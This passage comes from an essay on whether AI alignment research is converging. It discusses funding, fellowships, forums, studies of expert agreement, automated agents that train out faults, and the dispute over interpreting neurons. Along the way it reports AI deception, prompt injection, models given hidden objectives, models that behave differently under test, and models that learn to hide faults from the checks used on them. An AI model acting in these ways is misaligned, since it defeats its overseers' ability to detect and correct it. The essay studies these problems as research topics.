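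This method avoids conflicting specialist reviews like those von Foerster's proposals received in the 1970s. But it relies heavily on the judgment of very few people, and an applicant they reject may find no other funder who can offer a comparable sum. Coefficient Giving says it turns down many good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets.

A funder with such a large share of the money could try to make the field work on a common problem, as DARPA did with benchmarks. So far Coefficient Giving seems to choose teams more than a single agenda. Resolution, Redwood and Tsimerman's mathematicians start from different ideas of what the field needs. The Rockefeller Foundation supported Delbrück in a similar way, on a far smaller scale. If the grants hold the field together at all, they probably do so through a shared sense of urgency.

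Some groups protect themselves by having several donors. FAR.AI, an independent laboratory, raised more than $30 million this way and planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. Small donors and small projects can use Manifund, where all applications are public and several people with their own budgets decide independently what to fund. It made 234 grants in 2025, averaging about $26,000. Coefficient Giving made a similar number of grants, averaging about $1.8 million. A beginner with an unpopular idea is more likely to be funded when only one of many people has to like it, but $26,000 does not support a research program for long.

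Government grants are small by comparison. The UK government's AI Security Institute opened its Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million for outside researchers, and later contributions raised the fund to about £27 million. Some of this came from companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, so even the best-known public program depends partly on the firms whose products it is meant to make safer. Irving was the institute's chief scientist when the project began, and his new organization has received more than four times as much from a single private funder.

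### Fellowships

Coefficient Giving thinks there are now more promising projects than people to work on them. Most universities have no degree in alignment, so short fellowships supply much of the training. The best known is MATS, in which newcomers spend a few months doing research with an experienced mentor. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, which collects figures from other sources, reports that MATS takes more than 100 people a year and that 78 percent of its alumni work on alignment.

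The phage course took 26 years to train about 400 people, and MATS could train as many in four. But the phage course taught everyone the same methods, whereas each MATS fellow learns one mentor's approach, which may start from different assumptions than another fellow's. The program therefore supplies recruits to every established line of research, which helps each survive but doesn't bring them closer together. The high share of alumni who stay in the field is hard to interpret, because people who apply to MATS presumably already want such a career.

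Company fellowships are a more direct route to a job. Longterm Wiki reports that Anthropic paid its fellows $2,100 a week and hired more than 40 percent of them full time. Fellows like Ayonrinde work with people who know the company's methods well. Laboratories and universities hoping to hire the same people have to compete with Anthropic's salaries and computers, which is one reason Coefficient Giving now encourages the organizations it supports to pay more. Through Project Tailwind, it also looks for people, especially company employees, who might do more good by founding something new.

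### Forums and conferences

Alignment researchers have an online meeting place, which the earlier fields lacked. In November 2006 members of FHI helped start the group blog *Overcoming Bias*, which led to the web forum LessWrong. Researchers now use LessWrong and its more specialized companion, the Alignment Forum, to publish everything from half-finished ideas to major announcements. The DeepMind team explained its change of direction there and received dozens of comments.

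Soares found academic publishing a poor fit for MIRI's work. He knew of no venue in AI where researchers could simply report that they had been confused about a question and were now slightly less confused. Such results often sound obvious once stated, so reviewers are unlikely to be impressed.

Readers of Bourgon's 2024 announcement argued about whether this justified relying on forums. One said that academic publishing takes ten to a hundred times as long as an article in the press, and that forum posts reach decision-makers surprisingly often. Another found that reach worrying, because peer reviewers at least know the subject, while forum voters may not be able to tell a sound argument from a persuasive one. The second reader added that MIRI had held its views for decades, plenty of time to get them through peer review.

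Forums make it easy for a newcomer to challenge a well-known researcher in public, and they preserve the argument for later readers, whereas the first five Macy conferences left almost no record. But forum voters can reward whatever the regulars already believe. Machine learning conferences expose the work to people who do not share those beliefs. FHI organized some of the first meetings on AI risk, and researchers now hold workshops at the main machine learning conferences, such as one on technical AI governance at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. An experiment on a trained network can impress machine learning researchers, but a new definition of agency is more likely to stay on the forums, so theorists and experimenters may end up writing for different readers.

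## Whether alignment research is converging

A field whose theorists and experimenters write for different readers can still converge if both groups agree on which problems matter and what would count as solving them. Alignment researchers agree on some broad topics. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists risk assessment, defining what a system is for, and verifying that it works as specified. But researchers can all find their own work on such a list without sharing any standards, as they could on the hexagon in the Sloan report on cognitive science.

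More detailed evidence suggests that researchers have converged on how to measure some known faults in AI models. They agree much less on which new projects are worthwhile, what the basic parts of a neural network are, and what "alignment" covers.

### Agreement on good proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked experts to judge research proposals separately, which is the most direct way to measure convergence. The study was designed to test whether AI models could predict the experts' preferences. It started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's fellowship program. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted them, then wrote 135 new proposals in answer to 45 such questions.

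Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the new proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read the three proposals for each question and reported how confident they were. They then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements and revised its scores. The pairs did not talk to each other, so Baig and colleagues could check one researcher's preferences against those of the other pair. Random choices would agree half the time.

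| Preferences compared | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% |

Discussion alone did not bring the pairs closer to agreement. Agreement rose clearly above chance only for preferences that a researcher still held with strong confidence after discussion, and fewer than one in five preferences met that condition. The last row is based on fewer than 20 comparisons.

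To get more data, Baig and colleagues also compared proposals written for different questions. Often neither researcher in the other pair had scored both proposals, so the team drew a score for each proposal at random from the researchers who had scored it. They kept only confident preferences with a gap of at least two points, and let no proposal appear in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs of proposals. They could check 85 of these against the other researchers, who agreed 77 percent of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time.

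The 77 percent therefore measures how often researchers confirm a colleague's clearest preferences, and is weak evidence of how much the field agrees overall. The 53 percent is a better guide to ordinary proposals, though it may understate agreement. One AI system wrote all the proposals and the weaker ones had already been removed, so many of the rest may have been about equally good. The researchers also worked quickly, spending about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, according to a calculation by a reader of *TASTE*.

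The researchers may have done better than guessing despite their low agreement. Suppose one proposal in each pair is better, and each researcher independently picks it 62 percent of the time. Two researchers will then agree on about 53 percent of pairs (0.62² + 0.38²). By the same calculation, 77 percent agreement would require each to be right about 87 percent of the time.

For a rough comparison, *InsightPro* (2026) had three experts score 72 AI-generated research ideas from 12 domains. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.57. If the scores follow a bell curve, two of these experts would put about 69 percent of pairs of ideas in the same order. But the ideas came from six systems and probably varied more in quality, which makes agreement easier.

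Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and classified the causes of disagreement. In 17 percent of disagreements someone had misread the proposal, and in 9 percent someone did not know about earlier work. More often, the researchers expected different experimental results (23 percent) or gave different weight to a project's importance, novelty and chance of success (21 percent). New evidence could resolve the disagreements about results, but researchers can differ in how they weigh a project's merits even in a mature science.

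A broader group would probably agree even less. All ten researchers came from MATS or the Constellation research center, and the original proposals were all for experimental work, so nobody had to compare an experiment on a trained model with a new definition of agency.

### Ten faults that researchers can measure

Researchers can settle disagreements more easily once they accept a common test. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten failures that already had public benchmarks, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document).

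They had AI agents look for ways to train these faults out of small open models. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would propose a method, train the model for about half an hour on one processor, and post the result on a leaderboard the other agents could read.

Each method was scored by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed. For example, training that raises the share of honest answers from 40 to 70 percent closes half the gap. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them before taking a root. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of one third, but a geometric mean of zero. This stopped the agents from getting a high score by doing well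 on only some of the benchmarks.

For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents trained against only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over, which is a good reason for a field not to rely on a single test.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours developing an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which people had made proposals. The comparison was uneven because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' score was also the highest of about 150 noisy scores, so luck probably raised it.

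The study shows how far convergence can go on a well-defined problem. Chen and colleagues released their code and benchmarks, so anyone who doubts the ranking can repeat the tests, much as geneticists could repeat the fluctuation test. The agents mostly settled on whichever method dominated the literature. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods retrained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On two faults, though, they switched to another kind of training once it performed better.

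Teams of agents that tried a wider range of ideas did not score higher. When Chen and colleagues made agents propose only novel methods, the winner did much better in open-ended tests of power seeking but worse in tests of sycophancy.

Researchers already knew how to measure all ten faults. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that alignment also involves important "fuzzy" tasks whose results people cannot easily check. Automated research on these tasks could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. For instance, there is no benchmark for forecasts of whether a much more capable system would deceive its makers.

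### The dispute over neurons

Interpretability researchers disagree about what they should study inside a network. Neurons, the simple units that combine incoming signals, are the obvious candidates, but researchers have found many that respond to apparently unrelated things. The most famous, in an early image-recognition model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with fewer neurons than concepts stores unrelated concepts in overlapping combinations of neurons. Two neurons could represent three concepts, for example, if one fired for cats, the other for cars, and both for bread. This would work as long as cats and cars rarely appeared together, but neither neuron would have a single meaning. Many researchers therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the first network's activity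 into "features" that they could study instead of individual neurons.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition, including an example Cammarata had helped to discover. When he retrained the early image model with ordinary design improvements, the share of neurons in its last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100 percent. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90 percent of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activity separately.

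In Cammarata's account, many neurons that seem to have several functions developed them in sequence, each from the one before. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He acknowledges that his percentages depend on how strictly one defines a single function.

Anthropic researchers found related evidence by examining how a neuron affects a model's output as well as what makes it fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that fires for both a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to produce the word "John". A researcher who looked only at the inputs would think the neuron had two unrelated functions. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed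 two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

Other researchers doubt that this changes much. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of how the best models work, and thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field.

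The dispute has at least produced tests that both sides can run. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features from autoencoders. A description is sparse if only a few of its parts matter at a time. Then in November, Cammarata's colleagues published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), in which they switched off all but the most active neurons in a model. When they kept about 7.8 percent of the neurons, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent.

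Eighteen days later, a pseudonymous researcher had applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reported that Gemma 3 models needed between 21.5 and 37.9 percent of their neurons to stay within that limit. The share fell as the models grew, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Some of the difference from the earlier result may come from model design, since the model in that result used only some of its parts for each word.

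Unlike Kuhn's early writers on optics, these researchers can check one another's numbers, but they do not always measure the same thing. For example, Cammarata could be right that most neurons have one clear job, and a model could still use too many neurons at once for anyone to follow. Practical tests have not produced a clear winner either. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons could steer a model about as well as trained tools, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

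Cammarata recommends "rapid normal science" on neurons and circuits, which are groups of connected neurons that carry out a task. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that researchers first need a clearer idea of what a circuit is. Seemingly minor questions, such as where one circuit ends and another begins, may be the main source of confusion.

### Behavior, internal activity and the meaning of alignment

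In *Towards Integrated Alignment*, Reis and La Cava (2025) see a deeper division between behavioral and representational research. Behavioral researchers study a model's inputs and outputs, while representational researchers study its internal activity. To find out whether a model is lying, for example, a behavioral researcher might ask it the same question with and without pressure to lie. A representational researcher might look for a pattern of activity that appears when the model gives answers it represents as false.

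Reis and La Cava report that the two groups communicate little and use different terms. Closed models add to the separation, because outsiders can study only their behavior. Behavioral researchers also disagree among themselves about how to evaluate models.

Reis and La Cava's evidence for this division comes mainly from reviews in which other researchers complain about it. Counting how often each group cites the other would be a better test. They also describe studies that combine the approaches. In one study, four teams examined a model that had been given a hidden objective in training, and one team found the objective by using both kinds of evidence.

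The division may be narrowing at Anthropic, where Lindsey's team examines a model's internal activity to catch problems that its outputs would not reveal. The difference in methods has not led to fragmentation, at least there.

Researchers may also want different things from alignment. *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) identifies three ideals in the machine learning literature: doing tasks reliably, showing good social judgment and not taking over. Progress toward one can hinder another. For instance, a model that refuses a harmful order may show good judgment, but it may be harder to correct if it relies too much on its own judgment. Two teams could therefore use the same benchmarks and still disagree about which score to raise.

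### Is "pre-paradigmatic" the right word?

People who call alignment pre-paradigmatic often mean that it lacks basic concepts. Soares made this argument for agent foundations, and CarolusRenniusVitellius makes a similar one for interpretability. If they are right, running more experiments now could be like cataloging electrical effects before anyone knew which ones mattered. But it is hard to know when a new concept is an improvement. MIRI spent years looking for better concepts and produced some, but they did not lead to a way of aligning a powerful AI.

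Others treat alignment as engineering. Control engineers kept improving feedback systems without a theory of the observer, while the cyberneticians disagreed about fundamentals. AI models are also artifacts, so researchers can change a model that misbehaves as well as explain it. Similarly, Potts writes in *Methodological disaster zone* that researchers in post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, did not declare their field in crisis when interpretability researchers did, but carried on and made progress.

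This works well for faults like the ten that Chen and colleagues studied, because a failed fix has minor consequences and researchers can try again. It works less well for a fault that appears only when a system is powerful enough to do serious harm. Engineers learn a great deal from failures, but they might not get a second attempt after one like that.

Early researchers of electricity took decades to stop arguing about first principles, but alignment researchers may have only a few years before AI surpasses human abilities. Lindsey's team therefore wants much of its work to help within 18 months. The short time available is a good reason not to wait for a paradigm, but it does not show that the field has one or can do without one. AI agents might speed up the search for a paradigm, though Chen and colleagues expect progress to slow when a fault appears only in tasks that last for days.

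Some researchers would rather back many approaches at once. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) describes Sequent, a nonprofit formed by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and Timaeus, a startup working on alignment theory. They think alignment is "not on track" and plan to pursue a range of research directions that lack resources elsewhere. Zollman's model supports this strategy in a small field with little data, where a few bad results can make everyone abandon a good idea.

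Reis and La Cava give another reason for variety, one specific to alignment. They imagine a cleaner who turns on the ceiling light, which sends most of the insects in a room under the sofas, and then removes the ones still in view. An inspector who uses the same light will see no insects. Similarly, developers who train and test a model with similar methods may only teach it to hide its faults from those methods. However, a portfolio of approaches is useful only if people can recognize which ones are working. Across all their preferences, the researchers in *TASTE* agreed only about half the time on which of two proposals was better.

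A final worry is that researchers are converging on problems where results come easily. Studies that produce a score are easier to publish and automate, and the agents' preference for established methods suggests that automation could reinforce existing habits. But choosing an easy problem can be wise. Delbrück took up phages because fruit flies were too complicated for him, and what he learned applied to other organisms because they all have genes.

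Whether alignment researchers should do the same depends on how much easy faults have in common with dangerous ones. An early test by Chen and colleagues is somewhat encouraging. They had Claude Sonnet 5 prepare training data for an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 examples, the unfinished model scored 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released version. But the test covered the same ten faults, so it shows that the approach can work on a larger model, not that it would catch a new kind of failure.

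Alignment probably fits Masterman's description of a field with too many techniques better than her description of a field with none. Work on benchmarks, neurons and monitors involves real puzzle-solving, each in a limited area. Agent foundations is closer to a field with no techniques, which may be why its researchers find "pre-paradigmatic" a more natural description than engineers do.

### Proposals for reform

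Shared benchmarks and model systems would do the most to make alignment research resemble the phage group. Reis and La Cava want companies to release model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, or at least let approved researchers examine them in a secure setting. They also propose a public database of known faults, similar to the one security experts keep for cyberattack methods.

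The comparison with phages fails mainly because AI models change so fast. Geneticists could study the same seven viruses for decades, but a model may be out of date within a year and a benchmark may become too easy. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. A single model can mislead a whole field, as a different strain of bacteria might have misled Luria and Delbrück. The neuron measurements already differ widely between models, so a common set of models should include several designs and sizes.

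The Macy meetings are a less encouraging precedent for conferences on foundations. Alignment theorists share more mathematics than the Macy members did, and they can test some ideas on a computer the same evening. Even so, the discussions in *TASTE* suggest that talk can correct a misreading or tell someone about earlier work, but cannot settle what an experiment will show. A conference might achieve more if rivals used it to agree on a test, such as one that both sides of the neuron dispute would accept, and met again once they had the result.

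Long grants would give researchers time for problems on which progress cannot yet be measured. The Rockefeller Foundation's support for Delbrück is the best argument for them, while von Foerster's laboratory and MIRI show that freedom does not guarantee a result. Delbrück was also unusually inexpensive to support, since he needed a salary and basic laboratory supplies. A researcher who studies the largest models needs expensive computers and a company's permission. Long grants are better suited to sustaining a rival approach than to bringing researchers into agreement, and they make less sense the sooner one expects very powerful AI.

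Integrated frameworks, which use behavioral and representational methods to check each other, resemble the foundations' efforts to connect the sciences of the mind. They are closer to the McDonnell–Pew program, which set a specific research aim, than to Sloan's call for communication. Alignment funders could similarly pay for studies in which one team tests a model's behavior, another analyzes its internal activity, and both predict what it will do next.

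Outside alignment researchers need permission to look inside the most capable models, whereas psychologists and neuroscientists could scan any willing volunteer. Alignment research also needs to keep some of its methods separate, a limit on integration that the brain sciences did not face. If developers train a model against every method they have, they will have no independent way to check it.
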